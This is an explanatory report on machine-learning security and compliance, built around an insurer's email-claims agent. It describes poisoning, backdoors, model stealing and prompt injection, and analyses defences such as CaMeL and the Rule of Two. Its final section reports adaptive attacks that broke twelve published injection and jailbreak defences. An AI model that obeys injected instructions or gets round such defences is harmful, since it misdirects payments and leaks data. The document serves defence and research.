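# Securing Machine Learning Systems in Use: Threat Models, Compliance and the Evidence for Each

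## What is being protected, from whom, and what compliance means

Machine learning security means protecting systems that contain machine-learned models from people who want to steal from them, manipulate them or stop them working. A machine-learned model is a program that gets its behaviour from patterns in data rather than from rules that somebody wrote. This gives attackers new methods, such as tampering with the data from which a model learns, searching for inputs that it misjudges or, if it is a language model, manipulating it through text such as an email. They can also use conventional attacks, because every model runs on computers that have passwords, networks and bugs.

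An organisation that runs such a system must also satisfy customers and regulators, who can rarely test it themselves and so ask for a certificate or an auditor's report. The harder half of the subject is judging how much one can infer from these documents about an attacker's chances of success, and even stating that question precisely requires some specific terms.

### The system is larger than the model

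For example, an insurer might run an assistant that handles customers' emailed claims for burst pipes or dented cars. The assistant uses a large language model, which is a model trained on a great deal of text to produce more text. It reads each email, looks up the sender's policy and, if the claim seems valid, issues a payment. This makes it an agent, a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, in this case a policy database and a payment service. A second, much smaller model, which the insurer trained on its own past claims, gives each new claim a fraud score.

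A deployed system is a model in real use together with its data, software, permissions, suppliers, operators and users. The language model, which the insurer probably rents, is only one part of the insurer's system. The system also includes the mail server, the code that assembles text for the model, the company that hosts the model, an open-source library that connects it to the tools, the policy records and the credential that lets the assistant make payments. The people in the system are the operators, who configure and supervise the assistant, and the claims handlers, who give it work.

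*LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) draws the boundary in much the same place. It counts interfaces, databases and the modules that process input and output as parts of the system, and argues that a security assessment has to cover the weaknesses of all of them. One of its examples is ChatGPT, where problems in open-source dependencies leaked the names, email addresses and payment details of active users without anyone having to fool the model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) goes further in its draft Cyber AI Profile of December 2025, which counts even the organisations that incorporate AI as "AI systems", according to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*.

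The boundary matters because permissions determine how much harm a mistake can do. With the payment tool, the insurer's assistant can lose money at any hour, whereas the same model without the tool could at worst send a wrong or indiscreet reply.

Some losses involve no attacker, as when the insurer's assistant misreads a policy and overpays an honest customer. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) distinguishes attacks on systems from harm caused by misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the US government's current name for AI.)

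### Threat models

A threat model specifies what is protected and an assumed attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) describes attackers by the same three properties.

Security specialists sort attackers' goals by whether they violate confidentiality, integrity or availability. An attack on confidentiality obtains secret information, such as other customers' records or the workings of the fraud model. An attack on integrity makes the system do the wrong thing to the attacker's advantage, such as paying a false claim. An attack on availability stops the system from working, for example by flooding the assistant with junk until real claims go unanswered. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a NIST taxonomy (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), adds misuse for models that generate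 text or images, which means getting round the owner's restrictions on what the model will produce.

Attackers differ in how much they know about the model they target. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and works through the ordinary interface. Grey-box attackers fall in between. Very few criminals have white-box knowledge of an insurer's fraud model, but researchers study this case because a defence that works against a fully informed attacker should also work against one who knows less.

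Capabilities are what the attacker can change or do. Vassilev and colleagues list four for generative systems: controlling some of the training data, sending queries, controlling outside resources that the model will read (documents, web pages), and controlling the model's parameters. Grosse and colleagues point out that research tends to treat such access as present or absent, while in a company it varies by degree. An employee or client may have access that a stranger lacks.

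### The attacks

Notation from Grosse and colleagues helps distinguish the attacks on predictive models. A classifier is a function F with many adjustable numbers ω, called weights. Training adjusts ω until F(ω, X) ≈ Y, where X is the training examples (past claims) and Y is the right answers (honest or fraudulent). In use, the model receives a new claim x and returns F(ω, x). An attacker can tamper with x, with X and Y, or with ω, or can change none of them and learn from the model's outputs.

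Evasion means altering the input x at the time of use so that the model misjudges it. A fraudster who has noticed that round sums attract suspicion, and claims £847 instead, has carried out a crude evasion. Researchers usually study subtler changes, often too small for a person to notice. Vassilev and colleagues mention altered images that led vision models to mistake stop signs for speed limit signs.

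Poisoning happens earlier. The attacker alters X or Y, and the trained model behaves badly. If the insurer retrains its fraud model every year on settled claims, a gang could file several small, unremarkable claims in the pattern it plans to exploit later. Grosse and colleagues classify poisoning as an attack on availability because it lowers the model's overall performance. Vassilev and colleagues also list forms that target integrity by changing the answer for only a few chosen inputs.

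A backdoor is poisoning that takes effect only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, such as a particular phrase in the claim. The model performs normally on all other inputs, so an ordinary accuracy test is unlikely to reveal the backdoor. The attacker usually needs access twice, first to plant the backdoor in the training data and later to present the trigger.

In model stealing, also called model extraction, an attacker sends many queries and uses the answers to build a copy of the model. The copy can be useful without being exact. Vassilev and colleagues note that stealing is often a step towards another attack. For example, a fraudster with a good copy of the fraud model can practise evading it in private, with close to white-box knowledge.

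Membership inference is an attack on privacy. The attacker has a person's record and wants to know whether the model was trained on it. The model's answers can reveal this because models tend to assign higher confidence to their predictions on training data. If the model was trained on insurance claims, confirming that a person's record was in the training data reveals that the person made a claim.

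Language models are also vulnerable because their instructions and data arrive in the same stream of text, and nothing in the design firmly separates the two. Vassilev and colleagues compare this with SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the system's own user and types instructions that override the operator's. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in content the model will read, such as an email or web page, so that the model acts for the attacker. Instructions in a customer's email to the claims assistant are indirect injection, because the insurer sets the task and the email is material for it. If the customer typed the same words to the assistant in a chat window, they would count as direct injection.

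A supply-chain attack compromises a package, model, dataset or service on which the target depends. Some publishers distribute a dataset only as a list of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker may be able to buy some of those domains and replace their content. They also report that backdoors in a ready-made model can persist after the buyer trains it further, so an insurer that adapts a downloaded model cannot assume that doing so removes them.

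The surrounding software is also open to ordinary attacks. For example, someone could steal a claims handler's password, log in to the payment console and approve their own claim. Vassilev and colleagues leave such attacks to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. That is reasonable for a taxonomy, but an insurer still has to plan for these attacks.

### Two attackers for the claims assistant

Suppose the insurer's security team considers two attackers. One is a customer who wants a payout that the policy does not cover. The other is an intruder who has taken over the account a small software firm uses to publish a library. The library connects the language model to email and payments, and the intruder has hidden code in its next update.

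| | Fraudulent customer | Compromised software supplier |
|---|---|---|
| What is protected | Claims money and other customers' records | The same, plus the payment credential and whatever else the assistant's software can reach |
| Goal | A payment outside the policy (integrity), perhaps a look at someone else's file (confidentiality) | Customer records in bulk (confidentiality), diverted payments (integrity) |
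| Knowledge | Black-box: the policy wording and the assistant's replies | All of the library's code, and the insurer's prompts, data and settings once the library runs |
| Capabilities | Sends emails and attachments, and can keep trying | Runs code inside the insurer's system with the assistant's permissions |
| Out of reach | Code, database, model weights | Systems that the assistant's software has no permission to use |

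The insurer's best defence against a malicious customer is to assume that the model will sometimes obey a malicious email, and to limit what the model can do when it does. Vassilev and colleagues similarly suggest treating models as untrusted components. The payment service can refuse to pay any account other than the one on the policy, or any sum above the cover. The policy lookup can return only the sender's own record, and a person can approve the larger payments. None of this stops a customer who lies about a burst pipe and sends a convincing photograph. That fraud would have worked on a human handler too, and it calls for the investigators insurers already employ.

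Almost none of these measures help against an attack through the supplier. The intruder sends no email for a filter to catch, and if the lookup rule runs inside the library, the malicious update can remove it. To protect itself, the insurer can stay on a version it has reviewed until somebody has examined the new one, keep the payment credential in a separate service, and block the assistant's software from connecting to unfamiliar addresses. A checksum, the digital fingerprint that shows whether a file has changed since its publisher released it, helps less here because the intruder is publishing from the supplier's own account, so the fingerprint of the malicious update will match.

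The check on the payee's account works against both attackers, the customer and the malicious library, if it runs in a separate payment service. If it runs in the assistant's own code, the library can skip it, so it works only against the customer. Either placement would satisfy the checklist item "payee verified before payment".

Which attacker deserves the money? Grosse and colleagues note that both sides weigh costs against benefits, and that a company will apply a defence only if it costs less than the attack's financial impact, given the likelihood of the attack. Strictly, the comparison should be with the part of the loss that the defence removes. A defence that costs C a year is worth buying if

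C < (n₀ − n₁) × L,

where L is the loss from one successful attack, and n₀ and n₁ are the successful attacks expected per year without and with the defence. Say that forty false claims a year succeed by email at £400 each, and that the payee check would stop thirty of them. It is worth up to £12,000 a year. Say that a supplier break-in would cost £2 million and comes once in fifty years, and that isolating the credential would halve the damage. That is worth up to £20,000. These figures are invented, but they show where the difficulty lies. The insurer can look up the £400 in its own books. "Once in fifty years" is a guess, and much of the disagreement over which attackers to plan for comes down to guesses like it.

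### From standard to certificate

Each of the measures above is a control, a technical or organisational measure meant to reduce a security risk. Compliance means meeting the written requirements of a law, standard or contract. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) uses the term conformity assessment for demonstrating that something meets such requirements, and ISO's *Conformity assessment* covers products, processes and people as well as systems.

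In outline, certification starts with a requirement in a standard, for instance that the organisation assess and treat its information security risks. The insurer writes a risk assessment, ranks wrongful payments among its highest risks, and adopts a control requiring two people to approve any claim payment above £500. The next step is an audit, an examination of evidence on whether the requirements are met. The auditor reads the risk assessment, interviews a few staff, and checks a sample of payments above £500 for two approvals each. If all is in order, the certification body issues a certificate. The auditor does not test the assistant by sending it a malicious email, and the control does not apply to a fraudster who asks for £499.

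ISO defines certification as an independent body's written assurance that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone, so the phrase "certified by ISO" is always wrong. Accreditation means that another independent body has recognised that the certifier works to international standards. It is optional, so a buyer who wants an accredited certifier has to check.

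Regulators also write requirements and send their own examiners. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, has given its examiners a framework for judging banks' use of AI in payments, fraud detection and customer service. The framework has separate sections on human-in-the-loop controls, vendor risk, cybersecurity and testing (OCC, 2026).

SOC 2 is one of four documents that come up constantly. It is an attestation, meaning that an auditor gives an opinion on an organisation's controls rather than issuing a certificate. It applies to companies that provide services to others, such as the host of the insurer's language model. According to the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) in its *Comparison of SOC 1®, SOC 2®, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), the examination concerns whether controls give "reasonable assurance" that the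 company achieved its own service commitments and system requirements, judged by criteria for security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A Type I report covers the design of the controls at a single date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, which Wolf & Company's *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports* puts at six to eighteen months, and includes the auditor's tests and their results.

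In a SOC 2 examination, the management of the company being examined may choose a "carve-out" treatment of its subcontractors, which leaves their controls outside the examination. The controls of the supplier in the insurer's second threat model could therefore go unexamined. The report is also for restricted use, and the AICPA intends it for readers who already understand the system and its risks. The Journal of Accountancy adds that a supplier's report helps a customer assess risk but does not relieve the customer of responsibility for it.

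ISO/IEC 27001 is a standard for an information security management system, the set of policies and routines by which an organisation finds and handles its security risks. ISO/IEC (2022), the current edition, applies to organisations of any type or size, and any organisation that claims conformity must meet every requirement in clauses 4 to 10. However, each organisation tailors how it treats its risks, so two certified insurers may use quite different controls. *ISO/IEC 27001 Information Security Management System*, by the certification body NSF, describes a three-year cycle with an audit each year and recertification in the third.

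ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO/IEC, 2023) applies the same idea to AI. Published in December 2023, it was the first standard for an AI management system and is meant for organisations that provide or use AI products. ISO lists safeguarding AI systems against threats among the standard's components, along with fairness, transparency and impact assessment. Certification covers how an organisation manages AI, not any particular model.

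NIST released its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in January 2023 as voluntary guidance to help organisations build trustworthiness into the design, use and evaluation of AI. NIST does not issue certificates for it. The agency is revising the framework, partly because a White House plan of July 2025 called for it to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

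### Why compliance and security can come apart

Compliance means that an organisation meets the requirements in a document. Logically, this neither implies nor follows from its system being secure against the attacks in a given threat model, even if the document covers attacks on AI.

An insurer can hold a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and have complete records while its assistant pays £499 to anyone whose email contains the right instructions. A small competitor may send money only to the account on the policy, after a person has checked the claim, and install only updates that its one careful engineer has read. It would resist the two attackers above fairly well, but it would fail the certification audit because it has no written risk assessment. According to ISO27001security, a guidance site for users of the standard, certification auditors look for departures from the mandatory requirements,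 while broader internal audits cover whether controls are adequate in practice.

Compliance and security might still go together most of the time. Preparing for an audit could lead a company to find its forgotten accounts and missing updates, in which case certified companies should have fewer break-ins. But the effort could also go into documents that nobody opens until the next audit. Or careful companies may be the ones that seek certificates, so that a certificate indicates good security without having caused it. Finding out which of these is true requires evidence about what certified and uncertified organisations do and what then happens to them, because the answer does not follow from definitions.

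## What can be argued from system design

The insurer can infer much about the claims assistant's security before anyone attacks it, from how its parts connect and what an attacker would gain.

### What an attack is worth

An attacker who is after money will try an attack when

p × G > c,

where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, G is the gain if it does, and c is the cost of the attempt, including the risk of punishment. Suppose a fraudster can email the assistant a claim with hidden instructions in it. The email takes £5 worth of effort, a success pays £400, and one email in fifty succeeds. The expected gain is £8, so the email is worth sending. If the insurer installs a filter that halves the success rate, the expected gain falls to £4 and this fraudster gives up. So a defence can be useful even if it sometimes fails.

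Many attacks also have an up-front cost. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) uses a toy model in which the value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the weakness and developing the exploit. Attacking an application with ten thousand users costs less than attacking one with ten million, but nowhere near a thousand times less, so attackers have preferred popular targets. The insurer's own prompts are an obscure target, but the language model it rents and the open-source library it uses are popular ones. If a reliable injection costs £2,000 to develop and then earns £200 per insurer, it loses £1,800 against one insurer and makes £2,000 against twenty that run the same software. Language models could lower the up-front cost, which would make more small targets worth attacking.

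The defender's condition is the one from the previous section, C < (n₀ − n₁) × L, where n₁ is the number of attacks that succeed despite the defence. The two inequalities interact because an attacker can choose among routes. Suppose a doctored photograph of a burst pipe costs £10 to make and works one time in ten. It earns £30 on average after costs, compared with £3 for the malicious email. A fraudster who knows both routes will send the photograph, however much the insurer spends on hardening the language model.

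So n₁ has to include the attackers who switch. The payee check in the earlier example was worth £12,000 a year because it stopped thirty false claims. If half of the fraudsters behind them come back with a photograph and get paid, the check prevents only fifteen losses and is worth £6,000.

### The systems view and its difficulties

Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) came to a similar view in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, after examining Microsoft systems with millions of users and having full access to them. Most research on evasion at the time studied a single image classifier and an attacker who could change every pixel very slightly. Evtimov and colleagues found that much cruder attacks were more likely and just as hard to stop. Many of the weaknesses lay in ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. If a model meant to reject invalid inputs let one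 through, the models after it ran on data outside their working range. The paper is an experience report without counts, so it is better evidence that such weaknesses exist than of how common they are.

Evtimov and colleagues aimed to raise the work factor, the effort an attack requires, until the attack is no longer worthwhile. Even attackers with complete knowledge of the software and the models seldom succeeded at the first attempt, so they suggested that a system stop responding after several bad inputs. The insurer could do this by freezing a sender's automatic claims after the third rejection, which raises c for a fraudster who needs fifty tries.

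They also found that four standard security practices fit machine learning poorly:

- **Checking inputs.** A programmer can define a valid date. For a camera that reads road signs, a valid input would exclude printed and projected pictures of signs, and no simple rule does that. A second model trained to reject them is probably open to evasion too.
- **Independent review.** Many security experts favour publishing a design so that outsiders can find its flaws. Publishing a model's weights hands attackers the most efficient way to compute inputs that fool it.
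- **Updates.** Code that processes a model's outputs often expects them to follow a particular distribution. Some systems had to run the old model beside the new one until enough new data had built up, and the weaknesses of the old one stayed exploitable in the meantime.
- **Sharing known weaknesses.** Conventional software has a public database of vulnerabilities. Evtimov and colleagues called for an equivalent for the failures of models.

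They advised leaving the model as it is and surrounding it with separate defences that engineers can change quickly. Several later designs for language models use the same approach, for a stronger reason.

### The confused deputy

Checking inputs is even harder for a language model because it receives instructions and data in a single stream, as the previous section described. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C argues that the popular comparison with SQL injection misleads people about how to prevent prompt injection. A programmer can prevent SQL injection with a parameterised query, which fixes the command first and supplies the user's text separately, so that the database never interprets that text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next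 token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far, whoever wrote them.

David C prefers to treat the model as a confused deputy, a program that misuses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. A stranger who cannot make payments from the insurer's account may be able to get the assistant to make one by sending an email. Programmers can repair a conventional confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and concludes that organisations should expect some risk from prompt injection to remain even after they reduce its likelihood and impact. A language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate that risk.

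Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, compare prompt injection to SQL injection, a comparison that David C warns against. They argue that recognising malicious text failed to stop SQL injection, while changing the structure worked. They and David C disagree less than this suggests, since both want ordinary, predictable software outside the model to decide which actions are allowed. Both arguments show that training and filtering cannot guarantee that an injection will fail, and experiments have borne this out for many published defences. Neither argument establishes how often injections will succeed.

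How much the missing guarantee matters depends on how freely an attacker can retry. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term prompt injection, harshly criticises products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, which he regards as a failing grade in web security. If each malicious email independently has a 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of n does is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which passes one half at fourteen emails and reaches 90% at forty-five. Such a filter can be nearly worthless against a data thief with a throwaway address, who loses nothing by sending another email. It can still be quite good against a customer who must file every attempt under a real name and policy number, since forty-four failures would attract attention.

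### Limiting the deputy's authority

Least privilege is the principle that each part of a system should have only the permissions its job requires. It dates from the 1970s, but agents make it more pressing because a company may give an agent a broad credential and rely on the model to use it sensibly. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is authorized to do there. David C relays a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. For example, while an insurer's assistant reads a customer's email, it should be able to do only what that customer could do alone, such as look at their own policy and file a claim.

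Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a test for one kind of harm, data theft. An agent is at risk if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The third is easy to overlook because stolen data can leave in the web address of an image that is loaded or a link that the user clicks.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the test to harmful actions. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties:

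- [A] it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should not run without supervision, such as a person's approval. The claims assistant has all three because it reads strangers' emails [A], sees policy records [B] and sends money [C]. The insurer could remove [A] by accepting claims only from its own staff, remove [B] by hiding the policy records, or restrict [C] by having a person release each payment. Only the last option would let the assistant still do much of its job.

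The rule is easy to apply but coarse. It treats a payment tool capped at £500 the same as one with no cap. It offers little protection against the compromised software supplier described in the previous section, whose code can act without an untrusted email. Meta calls the rule a supplement to least privilege and says that designs that satisfy it can still fail.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states a stricter principle, that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action. The paper describes six designs that approach this. The most restrictive, the action selector, lets the model choose from a fixed menu of actions and never shows it the results. In "plan-then-execute", the agent commits to a list of actions before reading anything untrusted.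 An injection in the user's calendar then cannot add an email to the plan, but it can alter the text of an email already in it.

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, gives computer-checked proofs about a version of this principle. The proofs compare an agent with a hypothetical twin that has the same plan and restrictions but never obeys untrusted text. The agent is secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that the twin would not also reveal. Dongol proves that an agent with a fixed plan meets this standard if it permanently loses every tool an injection could call no later than its first untrusted read. The main theorem assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call, that the timing of the model's obedience does not depend on secrets, and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. Removing the tools even slightly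 later is unsafe because the model can obey an injection before they are gone. Approval is similarly unsafe if a person approves the next email in general and not its exact contents, because an injected instruction can use up that approval to send something else.

Dongol notes that an agent whose every action is blocked would also count as secure. A claims assistant that lost its payment tool when it opened an email would be secure but would never pay a claim.

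### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is designed to let an agent act after reading untrusted text. It builds on an earlier proposal by Willison for two language models, a privileged one that plans and uses tools and a quarantined one that reads untrusted text and has no tools. Willison's design protects the choice of actions but not the data used in them. If the plan is to send Bob a document, a malicious meeting note can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address as Bob's.

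*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains how CaMeL closes this gap. Suppose a user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him of tomorrow's meeting.

1. The privileged model sees only this request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: fetch the email, extract an address, send a reminder to it.
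2. A special interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one step at a time.
3. For the extraction, the program calls the quarantined model, which reads the email and must return something in the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter tags each value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the tags record where the value came from and who may read it. Because the address came from an untrusted email, its tag marks it as untrusted too.
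5. Before each tool runs, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. If Bob's address is already on a trusted list, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the system can refuse or ask the user.

The design is meant to guarantee that untrusted text cannot add a tool call to the program, and that a value derived from that text cannot reach a tool where the policy forbids it. The text can still change permitted values and affect which of the program's existing branches runs.

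This depends on several assumptions. The user's request must contain no malicious text, which fails if the user pastes some in from a web page; *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists trust in the initial prompt among the design's gaps. Somebody must label the data sources correctly and write sensible policies, and the CaMeL paper acknowledges that maintaining those policies is a burden. The privileged model must also write a reasonable program. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a test in which the user asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a loop that could carry out whatever the file said, and two attacks succeeded through it when the policy checks were switched off.

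The interpreter must also track every flow of information, and Garby and colleagues found cases where it does not. For example, a program might set a variable called "rich" to true and change it to false only if the account balance is low. If the balance is high, the variable stays true. CaMeL tags a variable as secret only when a secret-dependent step alters it, so "rich" keeps its public tag even though it reveals that the balance is high. Garby and colleagues found another leak in the loop that retries failed programs, which sits outside the interpreter. CaMeL has no mathematical proof of soundness that would rule out such leaks. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's creators demonstrated two side channels (indirect ways to leak information).

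CaMeL's guarantee does not cover some attacks. CaMeL does not try to prevent an injection that only makes a summary misleading. It also cannot help when the user asks the agent to pay whatever a document says and an attacker has written the document. Garby and colleagues report that CaMeL's threat model excludes this second case, which they see as a limit of tracking where data flows rather than a weakness of one design.

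### What the protection costs

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's published result on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking and travel tasks, was 77% of tasks completed under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens, a rough measure of running cost.

In independent reruns, Garby and colleagues found a larger drop in task completion. They ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's sixteen banking tasks, three times each. With one model, it completed 32 of 48 runs without policy checks and 18 with them. With a second model, it completed 34 and 18. Sixteen tasks are too few for a precise estimate, and the interval around the 37.5% completion rate with checks is about 27 percentage points either way. But a drop is plausible, because many banking tasks require the agent to act on something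 it has just read. A more capable model would still be unable to complete a task that the policy forbids.

In the same tests, Garby and colleagues paired each of the sixteen tasks with nine attacks. The separation stops the attack in 97 of the 144 pairs before any policy applies, because the attack needed a tool call or file read that would never appear in the program for the user's task. Policy checks matter for the other 47.

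Like CaMeL, Progent, which checks each tool call against least-privilege rules, has drawbacks. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that develops agent-security tools, tested it with a small open model. Progent reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27%, and the agent needed about fifteen times as many model calls.

### The claims assistant, redesigned

The insurer has an advantage over the makers of general assistants. Every incoming email calls for much the same treatment, so its engineers can write the program once and review it, and no model has to plan anything:

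```
email  = next_claim_email()
claim  = reader_model(email)      # damage type, date, amount
policy = policy_of_verified_sender(email)
score  = fraud_model(claim, policy)

if claim.amount <= automatic_limit(policy) and score < threshold:
    pay(policy.account, claim.amount)
else:
    send_to_handler(email)
```

The reader model has no tools and can return only a damage type from a fixed list, a date and a number. An instruction in an email to pay a stranger's account cannot change the payee, because the program takes the account from the policy record. Since senders' addresses are easy to forge, the program must verify the sender before it looks up a policy. The automatic limit should also cover a whole year, or a fraudster could send ten small claims instead of one large one.

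An injection can still make the reader return a larger amount than the customer's story supports. A dishonest customer gains little from this, since they could have claimed the larger amount in the first place. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make a similar point about an agent that sorts invoices. They note that a malicious file can cause the agent to mark it as an invoice, but an attacker could get the same result by submitting an actual invoice.

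A strict CaMeL policy would forbid even this program, because the amount comes from an untrusted email and ends up in a payment. The insurer has to permit that flow deliberately. Information-flow designs do not solve the problem of paying an amount requested in an untrusted document, which is what a claims assistant is for. Tracing the amount to its source cannot establish that a pipe burst. The design limits how much a false claim can pay out, but the fraud model and the investigators have to detect the false claim.

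When a claim goes to a handler, the handler should see the original email, because an injection could make the reader model's summary describe a suspicious claim as routine. The payment rules, like the payee check in the previous section, must run in a separate service to remain effective against the compromised supplier. Narisetty and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker does not control the enforcement layer, but the intruder at the supplier may well control it.

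### Whether a restricted agent is still useful

One objection to these designs is that they forbid the very work people want agents to do. A user would like to tell an agent to "deal with whatever this email asks". Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AutoDojo* that injections succeed much more often when the user lets the content determine the action in this way. They also observed that users typically delegate details instead of spelling them out.

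The best evidence for the objection comes from *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026). Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after seeing something new, which favours defences that fix the plan in advance. *AgentDyn* has 60 tasks that all require replanning and include helpful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page that tells the agent to log in first. Task completion fell sharply with CaMeL and other defences that rely on an initial plan.

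Beurer-Kellner and colleagues defend restricted agents and accept the loss of generality. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can be made reliably safe, and would rather build agents for particular jobs. Even for an email assistant, they expect that the choice and order of actions will rarely need to depend on untrusted text.

Some of the loss also comes from particular implementations. CaMeL's planner must write code to process a tool's output before seeing any of it, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that CaMeL needed full descriptions of the output formats to be reasonably useful. Writing these descriptions is a modest, one-time job. Garby and colleagues built an alternative agent, Randori, that tests its program on simulated tools and lets the planner approve specific uses of untrusted data in advance. With the same model, Randori completed 36 of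 48 banking runs, while CaMeL completed 18 with its checks on. Across three models, attacks on Randori succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs, both on a task that told the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file.

Randori's result shows that careful exceptions can recover much of the usefulness on predictable tasks. Garby and colleagues tested it only on banking, so the result does not resolve Li and colleagues' objection about tasks that require replanning. But a benchmark in which every task requires replanning is weak evidence about a workload in which few do. An insurer can check its own workload by going through last year's emails and counting how many the fixed program would have handled.

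Lost usefulness then enters the defender's inequality as a cost. If U is the yearly cost of work the restricted system can no longer do, the redesign is worth buying when

C + U < (n₀ − n₁) × L.

Suppose the program handles 18,000 of 20,000 claims a year and staff process the rest at £9 each, so U is £18,000. The forty false claims in the earlier example cost £16,000 in total, so the redesign would not pay for itself even if it stopped them all. Suppose it also prevents, on average, one theft of customer records every two hundred years, and that such a theft would cost £2 million. That is worth another £10,000 a year, which leaves up to £8,000 a year for building and maintaining the new system. If the true figure is one theft every two thousand years, the insurer should keep the old assistant and accept the fraud.

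## Experiments that attack models and their defences

Arguments from design show that filters and training cannot guarantee that an injection will fail. The insurer also needs to know how well these defences work in practice, and the most direct way to find out is to attack them. Researchers set up a model or an agent, state what the attacker may know and do, make many attempts, and report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that succeed. That rate depends on the attacker as much as on the defence, so almost any defence looks good against a weak attacker.

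The early evidence came from research on image classifiers, which showed in 2013 and 2014 that slight changes to an input could make a classifier misjudge it. The attacker computes a gradient, which measures how a small change in each pixel affects the model's output, and adjusts the pixels step by step in the most damaging direction. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) recounts how variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences published at leading conferences. In 2017, for example, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting altered images, because an attacker can search for an image that fools both the classifier and the detector. This was an adaptive attack, meaning one that the attacker designs or tunes against a particular defence. Training classifiers on a fixed set of altered images also failed. Generating fresh attacks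 throughout training helped, but only against the kind of attack used in training.

### Twelve defences, attacked again

Nasr and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argue that research on language models has neglected this lesson. Researchers usually tested a defence on a fixed list of malicious prompts that had worked on some earlier model, or ran a general-purpose attack program with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues instead attacked twelve published defences, choosing an attack to suit each. Some of these defences address prompt injection, and others address jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get harmful content out of the model.

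In all the attacks, the attacker repeatedly proposes texts, scores how close each came to working, and uses the best ones to write new candidates. The four families differ mainly in how they produce the candidates. Gradient attacks calculate which changes to the text would bring the model closer to the output the attacker wants. They are less reliable on text than on images, because nobody can change a word by a tiny amount, and Nasr and colleagues used them against only one defence. In reinforcement learning, a second language model writes the attacks, and training rewards it for the ones that score well. Search attacks imitate natural selection, with a language model producing variations on the most promising texts so far. In the last family, people write the attacks. More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes, and they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions after each attempt.

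The original papers for most of the twelve defences reported attack success rates near zero. On the AgentDojo benchmark, the standard fixed attacks got past Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching as little as 1% of the time and MetaSecAlign 2% of the time, while the adaptive attacks succeeded far more often.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the untrusted text so that the model can tell it from the user's instructions | Above 95% |
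| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds wording to the prompt, optimised against known jailbreaks | 96% by gradient, 98% by reinforcement learning |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of injections | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains a model for agents on examples of injections | 96% |
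| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate classifier flags malicious text | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | A separate classifier flags malicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the incoming text stops a model from repeating a secret word | Every case tested |
| MELON | Reruns the agent with a harmless request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

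The human contestants beat every challenge they faced. On a selected subset, they succeeded in every case and the search program succeeded in 69%, but this compares the combined results of hundreds of people with those of a single program.

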